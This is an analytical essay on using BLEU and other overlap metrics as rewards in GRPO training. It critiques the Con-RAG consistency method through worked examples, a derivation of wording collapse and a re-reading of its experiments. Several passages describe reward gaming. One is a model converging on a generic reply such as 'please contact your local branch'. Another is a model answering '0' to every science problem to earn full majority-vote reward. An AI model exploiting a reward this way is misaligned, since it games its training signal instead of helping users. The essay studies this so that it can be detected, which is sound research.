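Translation researchers knew that BLEU can rank a wrong answer above a reworded correct one long before anyone trained a chatbot with it. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the reference translation "This did not bother anybody" and two other good translations, "This didn't bother anybody" and "Nobody was bothered by this". The table shows how both score against the reference, along with two invented sentences that mean something else. The scoring ignores capitals and full stops and counts "didn't" as one word.

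| Compared with "This did not bother anybody" | Same meaning? | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This didn't bother anybody | Yes | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Nobody was bothered by this | Yes | 0.20 | 0 |
| This did bother somebody | No | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| This did not bother everybody | No | 0.80 | 0.77 |

"This did bother somebody" contradicts the reference and scores the same as the version with "didn't". The last sentence, which suggests that some people were unhappy, scores highest.

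Real data contain similar pairs. *Paraphrase Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) reports two Quora questions, "are analogue clocks better than digital" and "is analogue better than digital", that share most of their words, though only the first is about clocks. *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators* (Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.31 between BLEU and human similarity ratings on a standard set of sentence pairs. A neural model trained on other pairs from the same collection reached 0.92.

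Adding more references helps only slightly. For 500 sentences, Bawden and colleagues had two native English speakers write five paraphrases of each reference, as different from one another as possible. Adding these changed BLEU's choice between two translations from wrong to right in 8.30% of comparisons, and from right to wrong in 6.46%. BLEU with several references gives full credit for a match with any one of them. Con-RAG also compares each rollout with several texts, but it averages the scores, so an unusual wording that matches one rollout in four still loses most of its reward.

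### The warranty example

The following invented example shows how this affects a training step. A shop's assistant answers a question about a two-year warranty. For all but one paraphrase of the question, every rollout reads "the warranty ends after two years". The remaining paraphrase has three rollouts, which are that same sentence, a correct rewording, and a wrong answer. Because the rollouts for the other paraphrases are identical, the average BLEU-2 of each of these three is its score against the sentence they share.

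| Rollout | Matching words | Matching word pairs | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the warranty ends after two years" | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| "cover lasts for twenty-four months" | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| "the warranty ends after three years" | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0.707 |

The wrong answer has "three" in place of "two", so it matches five of the reference's six words and three of its five word pairs, missing "after two" and "two years". Its score is √(5/6 × 3/5) = √0.5 = 0.707, with no brevity penalty because the lengths are equal.

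GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages:

- The mean reward is (1 + 0 + 0.707)/3 = 0.569.
- The differences from the mean are 0.431, −0.569 and 0.138.
- Their squares are 0.186, 0.324 and 0.019, which average 0.176, so the standard deviation is 0.420.
- Dividing the differences by 0.420 gives advantages of 1.03, −1.36 and 0.33.

A perfect judge of meaning would give rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The mean would be 0.667 and the standard deviation 0.471.

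| Rollout | Advantage with BLEU-2 | Advantage with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| Correct, reworded | −1.36 | 0.71 |
| Wrong | 0.33 | −1.41 |

BLEU-2 pushes the probability of two of the three rollouts in the wrong direction, making the incorrect "three years" more likely and the correct "twenty-four months" less likely.

Counting longer sequences lowers the wrong answer's score, but it still ranks above the reworded correct one. In the wrong answer, 2 of the 4 three-word sequences match, as does 1 of the 3 four-word sequences. Its BLEU-4 is the fourth root of 5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3, or 0.537.

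| | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-3 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer's reward | 0.833 | 0.707 | 0.630 | 0.537 |
| Wrong answer's advantage | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Reworded answer's advantage | −1.40 | −1.36 | −1.32 | −1.25 |

The other two rewards are 1 and 0, so the wrong answer has a positive advantage whenever its reward exceeds 0.5. Even BLEU-4 therefore reinforces it slightly.

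Changing "ends" to "expires" would lower the BLEU score exactly as much as changing "two" to "three", because each swap removes one matching word and two matching word pairs. *Using Deep Learning to Generate Semantically Correct Hindi Captions* (2026) similarly notes that BLEU penalises dropping an "a" as much as changing "NASA" to "ESA".

The penalty for a wrong number also shrinks as answers get longer. If two answers of L words differ in one word that is neither first nor last, and no words repeat, their BLEU-2 is √((L − 3)/L). That is 0.707 for six words but 0.97 for fifty, about the length of Con-RAG's long rollouts. A fifty-word answer with the wrong warranty period would lose 3% of its reward, while a correct but reworded answer could lose most of it.

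The wrong answer does well here only because the reworded one does worse. If the group had contained two copies of the common sentence and one wrong answer, the rewards would have been 1, 1 and 0.707, giving the wrong answer an advantage of −1.41. So as the reworded answer becomes rare, training also starts to make "three years" less likely. The model would probably end up always giving the correct warranty period in the same words.

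### Why training settles on one wording

A short derivation shows that this narrowing is general. Suppose a model has several wordings of an answer and uses wording i with probability pᵢ, whichever paraphrase of the question it receives. Two rollouts have a similarity of 1 if their wording is the same and s if it differs. A rollout with wording i meets its own wording with probability pᵢ, so its expected reward is

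rᵢ = pᵢ + s(1 − pᵢ).

Averaging over all the wordings gives the model's expected reward,

Σp² + s(1 − Σp²),

where Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities, is the chance that two rollouts have the same wording. With four equally likely wordings and s = 0.3, the expected reward is 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.475. With a single wording it is 1. The model can therefore more than double its reward without improving the content of its answers at all.

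By the formula for rᵢ, the reward for wording i exceeds the reward for wording j by (1 − s)(pᵢ − pⱼ), so the more common wording always gets the higher reward. Training then makes that wording even more common, which widens the gap. Four equally common wordings would get equal rewards, but one of them will appear more often in some batch by chance, and its lead can then grow.

Researchers who study diversity measure almost the same quantity, but they want responses to differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) measures diversity with Rao's quadratic entropy, the average dissimilarity between pairs of responses. If dissimilarity is one minus similarity, the expected reward above is one minus this entropy, so a higher reward means less diversity.

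A higher s shrinks the gaps between wordings. BLEU-1 usually gives a higher s than BLEU-4 because it ignores word order. Compared with "the warranty ends after two years", the reordered "after two years the warranty ends" has a BLEU-1 of 1, a BLEU-2 of 0.89 and an unsmoothed BLEU-4 of 0. Training on BLEU-1 would therefore not push the model to choose between these two sentences, while their BLEU-4 score is the same as if they shared no words. But BLEU-1 also penalizes the wrong answer "three years" the least.

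However, GRPO can undo the benefit of a higher s. For example, ten rollouts might contain four wordings that occur four, three, two and one times, in proportion to the model's probabilities.

| Share of rollouts | Reward, s = 0 | Reward, s = 0.3 | Reward, s = 0.6 | Advantage in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.76 | +1 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 | −1 |
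| 10% | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 | −2 |

Raising s from 0 to 0.6 cuts the reward gap between the most common and rarest wordings from 0.30 to 0.12. It also cuts the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages, which are divided by the standard deviation, stay the same. A higher s still helps if the algorithm skips this division. It also helps if the reward includes an accuracy term, because differences in wording then account for less of the variation in total reward. Real wordings don't all overlap equally, so a metric that scores close variants near 1 can keep some of them from being penalized.

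Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse the case where s is 0, so only identical answers count as agreeing. In their idealised model of training on one question, they prove that the language model almost always commits to the answer that was most common at the start, unless some other term keeps the probabilities spread out. A higher sampling temperature changes only how fast this happens. In an experiment on mathematics problems with a majority-vote reward, the model initially gave varied answers to some problems, and after 200 steps it had settled on a single answer for 66 to 79% of them. Adding a bonus for rare answers to the reward before the division cut that to under 2%, but also lowered accuracy on a single attempt from 48.1% to 36.5%. The bonus would suit a bank poorly because it rewards differences in content as much as differences in phrasing.

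He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call the process "rich-get-richer". They trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confidence in its own output. The model's preferred answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right on only three problems, and training strengthened the initial preference on the other 22.

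Both analyses treat each question separately, but in practice one model answers them all. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) points out that theories that consider one question at a time cannot explain why models trained on majority votes sometimes end up giving the same answer to every problem. Wording could converge in a similar way, for instance if the model began using the same stock opening for unrelated questions.

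*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argued that training translation systems with reinforcement learning mostly makes likely words more likely, because the model seldom samples the others. A reply, *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), showed that unlikely words can become more likely too. This can happen with a fixed reference because a rare word that matches it earns a high reward. Under an agreement reward, however, a rare wording scores poorly because it is rare.

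### How a wrong answer can win against a correct majority

The same arithmetic can favour a wrong answer even if most rollouts are right. Suppose 60% of rollouts are correct but divide equally among four wordings, while the other 40% make the same mistake in identical words. Each correct wording then has a probability of 0.15. If any two different wordings have a similarity of 0.3, the expected reward is 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.405 for a correct rollout and 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58 for a wrong one. If the reward compared meaning instead of wording, these would be 0.6 and 0.4. The correct answer scores lower with BLEU because its rollouts are divided among several wordings, so training would make the mistake more common.

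The Con-RAG paper argues that made-up answers vary more than correct ones. If so, wrong answers, rather than correct ones, would lose reward for differing from each other. Wrong answers are less likely to vary more when the task is to explain something, because a model can phrase a correct explanation in many ways, while a popular misconception may come with a stock phrase.

### When the problem is mild

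The reworded warranty answer is an extreme case because it shares no words with the others. Rollouts from one model usually have more in common. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected answers from 42 models to 30 prompts and their paraphrases, and found that rewording the prompts lowered the average similarity of the answers by only 0.04. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) argues that rollouts in one group should also be more similar in form than chance would predict, especially with stronger models.

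A more typical rewording would be "the warranty lasts for two years". It matches four of six words and two of five word pairs, so its BLEU-2 is 0.516. If it replaces the "twenty-four months" answer, the three advantages become 1.30, −1.13 and −0.17. The wrong answer still ranks above the reworded one, but its advantage is now negative, so training no longer reinforces it.

The strength of this defence depends on the length of the answers. *Artificial Hivemind* measured similarity with sentence embeddings, which can be close even when the wording differs. Before training, most pairs of Llama's ELI5 answers agreed in content, but their average BLEU was very low. Its short TriviaQA answers shared much more wording. The surface-form problem should therefore be much worse for explanations than for trivia.

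There are few ways to reword a very short answer such as "Canberra", but dates are an exception. Both "Nov. 16, 2025" and "17 November 2025" match two of the three words in "16 November 2025", so BLEU-1 gives the reformatted date and the wrong date the same score. Unsmoothed BLEU-4 can't distinguish them either. As *Natural Language Generation for Electronic Health Records* (2018) explains, a three-word text contains no four-word sequences, so BLEU-4 without smoothing is zero for anything compared with it.

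The warranty example also has no accuracy term. Suppose the total reward is BLEU-2 plus one point if a perfect checker marks the answer correct. The rewards become 2 for the common sentence, 1 for the reworded answer and 0.707 for the wrong one, so both correct answers now rank above the wrong one. But the reworded answer is still below the group's average of 1.24, so training still makes it less likely. Its advantage would be positive only if a correct answer earned more than 1.71 points.

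Con-RAG's accuracy term would help less, because token F1 also counts shared words. If the reference answer is "two years", the three rollouts have F1 scores of 0.5, 0 and 0.25. Adding these to BLEU-2 gives 1.5, 0 and 0.957, so the wrong answer still has a positive advantage.

Over a whole training run, the reward needs to give correct answers more than wrong ones on average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a formula for a checker that sometimes rewards wrong answers and sometimes rejects right ones. Such a checker favours correct answers on average as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. In the warranty example, wrong answers earn 0.707, which acts like the rate of rewarding wrong answers. The reward therefore favours correct answers overall if fewer than about 29% of them use the unmatched wording. However, the formula assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer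 is correct. BLEU makes its errors on the same wordings every time, so training would gradually remove the unmatched wording even if fewer than 29% of correct answers used it.

A model can still learn when its reward rejects some correct answers. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a checker that rejected every answer in English, including correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its performance on the task then improved, though later than it would have otherwise. But BLEU also rewards some wrong answers, which that checker never did.

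People's ratings also suggest that an imperfect word-overlap reward can be better than none. Li and colleagues trained a model to paraphrase questions, rewarding it for overlap with a reference as measured by ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the paraphrases' score for closeness in meaning from 3.23 to 3.56 on a five-point scale. With a learned judge of meaning as the reward instead, the score reached 4.08. On a harder version of the task, the scores were 2.34 before reinforcement learning, 2.58 with ROUGE-2 and 3.20 with the judge.

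The example assumes that "twenty-four months" is as good as "two years", but some organisations want fixed wording. A bank may have to give a legal disclosure in the exact words its lawyers approved, so marking down a paraphrase would be correct. But an agreement reward is an odd way to achieve this, because it reinforces whichever wording the model already tends to use. Rewarding overlap with the approved text would be more direct, and inserting that text automatically would be safer still. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* warns that enforcing agreement on open-ended questions may remove legitimate differences, such as alternative valid perspectives.

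## What happened when Con-RAG's similarity measure was changed

The arithmetic in the warranty example suggests rewards that count longer word sequences should penalise rewording more, and rewards that compare meanings should penalise it less. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* reports an experiment on each. In one, Hamman and colleagues compared BLEU-2 with five other lexical metrics. In the other, they replaced BLEU-2 with BERTScore, which gives credit for synonyms.

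### Six lexical metrics on ELI5

The first experiment used Qwen-2.5-3B and the long explanations of ELI5. The researchers trained the model with each metric in turn as the group similarity reward. Exact match scores two rollouts 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. Results are in percent, except lexical consistency, which is a BLEU score from 0 to 100.

| Reward | Judged accuracy | End-to-end, information | End-to-end, lexical | Same documents, information |
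|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (plain RAG) | 38.0 | 35.3 | 6.6 | 62.3 |
| BLEU-1 | 54.0 | 38.2 | 6.9 | 69.8 |
| BLEU-2 | 58.0 | 42.0 | 9.2 | 67.5 |
| BLEU-3 | 49.0 | 36.3 | 6.7 | 66.0 |
| BLEU-4 | 50.0 | 36.2 | 6.4 | 66.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 46.0 | 35.2 | 6.1 | 65.2 |
| Exact match | 49.0 | 37.7 | 6.6 | 66.2 |

BLEU-2 scored highest on every metric except consistency when the documents were the same, where BLEU-1 did better. Hamman and colleagues attribute the ranking to strictness, arguing that matching long word sequences or requiring an exact match penalises valid rewordings.

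The four BLEU rows fit this explanation reasonably well, but ROUGE-L and exact match do not. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, which makes it more tolerant than BLEU-3 or BLEU-4, yet it came last. Exact match is the strictest measure possible, and it came third on end-to-end information consistency.

A model that learned from a BLEU-4 reward should give answers that share more wording, but lexical consistency fell from 6.6 to 6.4. If training did not make the wording more uniform, it is hard to attribute the poor result to the loss of valid rewordings. A weak training signal seems more likely. Training rollouts use a temperature of 1.0, at which untrained Qwen's answers to different wordings of a question have an average BLEU of only 2.5 out of 100. With so little initial overlap, a reward based on three- or four-word sequences may depend mostly on chance matches.

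### Exact match as an accidental control

The model should learn almost nothing about long answers from an exact-match reward. If two rollouts had a 90% chance of choosing the same token at every step, the chance that all 64 tokens match would be 0.9^64, or about 1 in 850. Real rollouts with different prompts and documents match far less often than that. When no rollouts match, every reward is 0 and so is every advantage. The KL penalty has no effect either while the model is still at its starting point. The exact-match run therefore roughly shows how a model scores when training has hardly changed it.

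Its wording scores fit that description. Its lexical consistency (6.6 end to end and 14.4 with the same documents) and its ROUGE against the reference answers (22.1) were identical to the untrained model's. But its judged accuracy was 49%, compared with 38% for the untrained model. Either training changed the content of the answers but left all three wording averages the same to one decimal place, or the testing differed between the two rows. If the testing differed, the row with 49% would be the fairer baseline. BLEU-2's gain would then shrink from 20 points to 9 in accuracy and from 6.7 to 4.3 in consistency, and BLEU-3, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L would show almost no gain in accuracy.

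Noise in the judge's verdicts probably explains only a small part of the gap. On TriviaQA, the paper reports scores for untrained Qwen with and without worked examples in its prompt. The two rows match on all five automatic measures, which suggests that they describe the same answers. Yet the judge rated 87.5% of the same-document pairs consistent in one row and 84.7% in the other, a difference of about three points, compared with eleven for accuracy.

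Qwen models have also improved after training on meaningless rewards. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One possible explanation is that Qwen had seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The same effect may not occur here, because Con-RAG's Qwen is a smaller, general-purpose model and explaining things is a very different task from mathematics. But a comparison of rewards on a Qwen model still needs a control, and the exact-match run is the closest this experiment has to one.

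Exact match can provide a useful signal on short answers, because a rollout has a fair chance of matching. Hamman and colleagues tried it as the accuracy part of the reward on TriviaQA, with BLEU-1 for agreement, and the trained model's exact-match score was 56.2%. A model trained with token F1 as the accuracy reward instead scored 60.0%, even though F1 trains for exact matches less directly. Partial credit may have helped by separating near misses from completely wrong answers.

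#### The effect of temperature

Changing how the untrained model picks its words affected accuracy more than most of the rewards did. On ELI5, the untrained model's accuracy is 38% when it always picks the most probable word, 48% when it samples at a temperature of 1.0, and 52% at 0.5. Only training with BLEU-1 or BLEU-2 as the reward raised accuracy above 52%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example of how temperature can change a score even when the model itself is unchanged. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. With ordinary sampling, it gets 2/3 of them right on average. If it always gives its more probable answer, it is right whenever that chance exceeds 1/2, which is 3/4 of the time.

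For Qwen, the shift was larger and went in the opposite direction. Con-RAG-trained Llama rose only from 59% to 60% on Natural Questions with the same change. Untrained Qwen therefore seems to do particularly badly when it always takes the most probable word, perhaps because it tends to repeat itself. Training on almost any reward might partly fix that, which would help explain why all six rewards beat the baseline on accuracy.

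### How much of the ranking could be chance

The paper has no error bars, and its checklist marks the question about them as not applicable. A rough calculation is still possible. The judged accuracies in the ELI5 table are again whole percentages, so the test set probably has about 100 questions. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller gives the standard error of a score as

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. For p = 0.58 and n = 100 this is 4.9 percentage points.

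Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of the noise, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of one model's score. Here the standard error is about 5 points, so a difference must reach about 10 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

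BLEU-2's 20-point lead over the untrained model easily passes this test, but its leads of 4 points over BLEU-1 and 8 over BLEU-4 do not. Its 12-point lead over ROUGE-L would pass if it were the only comparison, but with six rewards, some large gaps will arise by luck. If all six were equally good, the best would still beat the worst by about 9 points on average, and by more than 14 points one time in 20. The 12-point gap could therefore be due to luck.

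The consistency scores are harder to assess because the pairs of answers being compared are not independent. Five wordings of a question give ten pairs, so 100 questions give 1,000, but each answer appears in four pairs. Miller recommends correcting the standard error for such clusters, which tripled it on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. For a consistency score of 42%, the standard error would be 1.6 points if all 1,000 pairs were independent, and 4.9 points if the ten pairs for each question were always judged the same way. BLEU-2's lead of 5.8 points over BLEU-4 would be convincing with the smaller standard error but not with the larger one.

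These calculations account only for chance in which questions are in the test. Training also involves chance, so a second run with the same reward would produce a slightly different model. In its main results, the paper reports 42.8% for what appears to be the same BLEU-2 setup that scores 42.0% in this experiment. If the two figures come from separate runs, their closeness is reassuring.

BLEU-2 is a sensible choice of lexical metric on this evidence, since it has the highest scores. There is much less evidence for the explanation that matching longer sequences does worse because it penalises valid rewording.

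### BERTScore on Natural Questions

The second experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and Natural Questions. Hamman and colleagues replaced BLEU with BERTScore and kept all other settings the same, to find out whether Con-RAG's answers agree more in content only because they have come to use the same sentences.

The table also includes the four runs in which the researchers varied how many other rollouts each rollout is compared with. The rows are ordered by lexical consistency.

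| Reward | Comparisons per rollout | End-to-end, lexical | End-to-end, information | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (plain RAG) | – | 14.2 | 53.2 | 61.0 |
| BERTScore | 3 | 18.5 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| BLEU | 1 | 21.3 | 60.5 | 60.0 |
| BLEU (default) | 3 | 22.8 | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| BLEU | 25 | 23.5 | 59.8 | 63.0 |
| BLEU | 5 | 28.4 | 59.3 | 60.0 |
| BLEU | 2 | 31.3 | 59.3 | 59.0 |

The default BLEU run raised lexical consistency by 8.6 points over plain RAG, and the BERTScore run raised it by 4.3, half as much. Information consistency rose by 6.1 points with BLEU and 6.9 with BERTScore, or by 7.3 and 6.6 when every wording of a question came with the same documents. If the improvement in content depended on shared wording, the BERTScore run should have gained much less information consistency than the BLEU run, but the gains were similar.

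The other BLEU runs support the same conclusion, although the researchers do not use them for this purpose. Lexical consistency ranges from 21.3 to 31.3 across the five BLEU runs, while information consistency stays between 59.3% and 60.5%, so more shared wording did not bring more agreement in content. Because lexical consistency varies this much even when the reward is always BLEU, part of the drop to 18.5 with BERTScore could be chance. Still, 18.5 is lower than in any of the five BLEU runs, as one would expect from a reward that accepts synonyms.

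Like BLEU, BERTScore made the wording more uniform, because a token's closest match is usually the same token in a similar sentence. The experiment therefore compares a larger loss of variety with a smaller one, so it doesn't show that BLEU does no harm. It also doesn't measure what was lost. If training removed a clear explanation and kept an equally correct but clumsier one, the scores for accuracy and information consistency would stay the same.

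BERTScore may also miss some of the errors that BLEU misses. "Two" and "three" occur in similar sentences, so an encoder is likely to give them similar vectors, and "the warranty ends after three years" would probably still earn a high reward. If the two rewards reinforce many of the same wrong answers, we would expect them to produce similar accuracy. A comparison with a reliable judge of meaning would be a better test.

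The comparison is also imprecise because it used 100 questions. Accuracy was one point higher with BERTScore than with BLEU, which is compatible with BERTScore being anywhere from nine points worse to eleven points better.

### What the power figures measure

Hamman and colleagues argue for BLEU mainly because it uses less power. Average GPU power was 459 watts with BLEU and 629 watts with BERTScore, an increase of 37%. CPU power rose from 121 to 141 watts.

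Watts measure how fast a machine uses energy, so finding the total energy used by a training run also requires knowing how long it took. A run that draws 629 watts for 10 hours uses 6.3 kilowatt-hours, while one that draws 459 watts for 14 hours uses 6.4. Higher power can be a good sign if it means the processors spend less time waiting. The researchers mention logging both energy and power for the runs with different numbers of comparisons, but their table lists only power.

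It is also unclear which processors the figures cover. The researchers trained on eight A100 GPUs, each of which can draw 250 to 400 watts at full load, depending on the version. If 459 watts were the total for all eight, they would have been nearly idle on average.

BERTScore needs more computation than BLEU, but the difference may be smaller than the researchers suggest. They write that each comparison requires a run of the encoder. A program can instead encode each answer once and reuse the result, as with sentence embeddings. With six paraphrases and four rollouts each, that takes 24 encodings per question, compared with 144 if both texts are encoded again for each of the 72 comparisons. Typical BERTScore encoders have a few hundred million parameters, while the model that writes the answers has eight billion, so generating the rollouts should account for most of the computation with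 either reward.

### How the claim for BLEU changed

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, states that "BLEU consistently outperformed alternative similarity metrics". The evidence was the ELI5 experiment, which compared BLEU only with other lexical metrics. Two of the four BLEU variants did no better than exact match on information consistency. That version leaves BERTScore and entailment for future work.

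The current version includes the BERTScore experiment and changes the argument. It says the two rewards perform comparably and claims that BLEU has the best ratio of efficiency to performance. It also says the method doesn't depend on a particular similarity measure, so users with more computing power can choose one that tracks meaning more closely. It acknowledges that BLEU alone does not capture semantic consistency. The revised claim is more modest and fits the evidence better, although it now depends on a comparison of power use in watts.

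### Collapse

A reward for agreement alone is highest when all the answers to a question are identical, regardless of their content. If the bank's assistant replied "please contact your local branch" to every wording of every question, each reply would get a reward of 1, far more than useful explanations get. PS-GRPO compares answers only across wordings of the same question, so its reward doesn't discourage giving the same reply to different questions.

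In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) observed something similar with a majority-vote reward, which rewards a rollout for giving the most common answer in its group. Their Qwen2.5-3B model learned to answer "0" to different science problems and received the full reward. A model can also collapse onto specific but wrong answers, and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) attributes the falling accuracy in its own majority-vote runs to this.

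#### How the KL penalty restrains it

For long answers, Con-RAG relies on the KL penalty with β = 0.05 to prevent collapse. The formula for the penalty shows how it acts on a single token. As before, q is the token's probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the trained one. When an update begins, the strength of the push on a sampled token is

A + β(q − 1),

where A is the rollout's advantage. A positive total makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

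| Token's probability now, compared with the start | q | Penalty's contribution with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as high | 0.1 | −0.045 |
| The same | 1 | 0 |
| One tenth | 10 | +0.45 |
| One twentieth | 20 | +0.95 |

Advantages are typically around 1 in size, and the penalty subtracts at most 0.05 for each token of a stock phrase, however common the phrase becomes, so it does little to slow the phrase directly. It mainly protects the words that the phrase is replacing. If training has made a word 20 times rarer and a rollout uses it, the penalty adds 0.95, enough to cancel most of a typical negative advantage. But this works only when the model samples the word, which happens less often as the word gets rarer. A larger β strengthens the protection but slows learning.

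The researchers treat β = 0.05 as a starting point and recommend choosing the final value by having a language model judge accuracy on a small set of questions kept out of training. The training reward can't be used to choose it, because it always rises as β falls. Their evidence for 0.05 is that the runs using it did not collapse. They don't compare it with other values on long answers, so a weaker penalty might have worked just as well.

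They also report that training on agreement alone did not collapse on TriviaQA, and suggest that short answers leave little room for generic ones. The model that answered "0" to science problems is a counterexample, because its generic answer was very short. TriviaQA may instead be safer because its questions ask for names, places and dates, so no single short reply is plausible for all of them.

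#### Warning signs

Hamman and colleagues list several signs of collapse to watch for during training:

- Lexical consistency rises while information consistency or judged accuracy falls.
- Answers get shorter, or the share of distinct word sequences in them drops.
- The KL divergence from the starting model grows rapidly.

They advise increasing β if any of these appears. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) provides independent support for the last sign. Models trained on majority votes showed a sudden jump in both KL divergence and reward when their accuracy on held-out problems collapsed. Without the accuracy measurements, the jump in reward would have looked like progress.

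The researchers' example of the first sign is supervised fine-tuning on Natural Questions. It raised lexical consistency to 37.1 but lowered both information consistency, to 36.2%, and judged accuracy, to 22.0%.

The example shows that the measures can detect a model that has gone wrong, but supervised fine-tuning doesn't reward agreement, and collapse under a reward that does would probably look different. If the bank's assistant told everyone to contact their branch, or gave everyone the same wrong instruction, a judge would find its answers consistent, so information consistency would rise along with lexical consistency. Only accuracy or one of the other signs could then reveal the problem.

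Even the accuracy score could miss the first case, because "please contact your local branch" contains no factual error. A judge that checks only for errors might mark it correct, so the judge should also be instructed to check whether the answer addresses the question. BLEU could provide another check that takes little compute. Answers to unrelated questions should have almost no wording in common, so a rising BLEU score between them would suggest that the model has started to give the same reply to different questions.

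## Overlap with reference answers as a reward: BLEUBERI and PrefBERT

A model rewarded for overlap with a reference answer gains little from giving a stock reply, because such a reply shares few words with a good answer to the question. Two studies from 2025 tried such rewards on open-ended questions and instructions, with different results. In BLEUBERI, BLEU did nearly as well as a reward model, which is a language model trained to predict which answers people prefer. In the PrefBERT study, rewards based on ROUGE-L and BERTScore made models worse, according to GPT-4. Yapei Chang co-wrote both papers.

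*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* cites only the favourable result, BLEUBERI's, in support of its choice of BLEU.

### How often BLEU agrees with people

Before training any models, Chang and colleagues tested whether the answers people prefer also get higher BLEU scores. They used about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two unnamed models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. They left out ties and very short or very long answers. The BLEU scores measured how much each answer overlapped with reference answers to the same prompt, written by strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

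| Way of choosing | Agreement with the voter |
|---|---|
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU with five references | 74.2% |
| Reward models with 8 and 27 billion parameters | about 77% |

With 900 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. BLEU's lead over the length rule is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could explain much of its smaller deficit against the reward models. The length rule's score also shows how well length alone predicts the voters' preferences. BLEU accounts for length too, through its brevity penalty, but neither the penalty nor n-gram precision reached high agreement with the voters by itself.

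One of the paper's examples shows that BLEU can detect whether an answer follows the required format. The model must judge whether financial advice promising a 200% return is fraudulent, and answer in JSON, a structured data format, with fields for the reasoning and the verdict. Two answers correctly call the advice fraudulent, but only one uses the required format. That answer scores 8.7 out of 100 and the other 2.7, because the references contain the same field names. Both scores are very low by the standards of translation, but the test only requires the better answer to score higher.

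More references help because, with only one, an answer loses reward for departing from a single writer's wording, order and length. With five, an answer that takes another sensible approach is more likely to match one of them. Better references help because overlap is only worth rewarding if the reference has the right facts and follows the instructions. If the reference contains a mistake, answers that repeat it earn credit.

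BLEU agrees less well with people's judgments in mathematics and reasoning. A solution's correctness may depend on one number at the end, which affects only a handful of the n-grams in a long answer, so a wrong solution that follows the reference until its last step shares almost all of its text. Correct solutions can also share very little text if they use different methods. Chang and colleagues list mathematical reasoning and multilingual tasks among the areas where BLEU is vulnerable for this reason.

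### What BLEUBERI's training achieved

Chang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts with reference answers from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions. Models such as ChatGPT wrote about half of the references, and people wrote the rest. The researchers scored the untrained models' answers with BLEU, kept the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores, and trained the models on them using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt. For comparison, they also trained models on the same prompts with either an eight-billion-parameter reward model or supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers.

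GPT-4.1-mini then judged the trained models on four sets of difficult user prompts. The table gives the average scores out of 100. The Qwen models had only been pretrained, but the Llama model had already been through supervised fine-tuning because GRPO worked better on it that way.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
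| Supervised fine-tuning, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The larger Qwen model improved by 10.3 points when trained with BLEU and 11.6 with the reward model. The smaller one improved by 3.7 points with BLEU and 6.1 with the reward model. Choosing the prompts by BLEU could have put the reward model at a disadvantage, so Chang and colleagues also trained with the reward model on the 5,000 prompts that it scored lowest. The resulting averages were no better.

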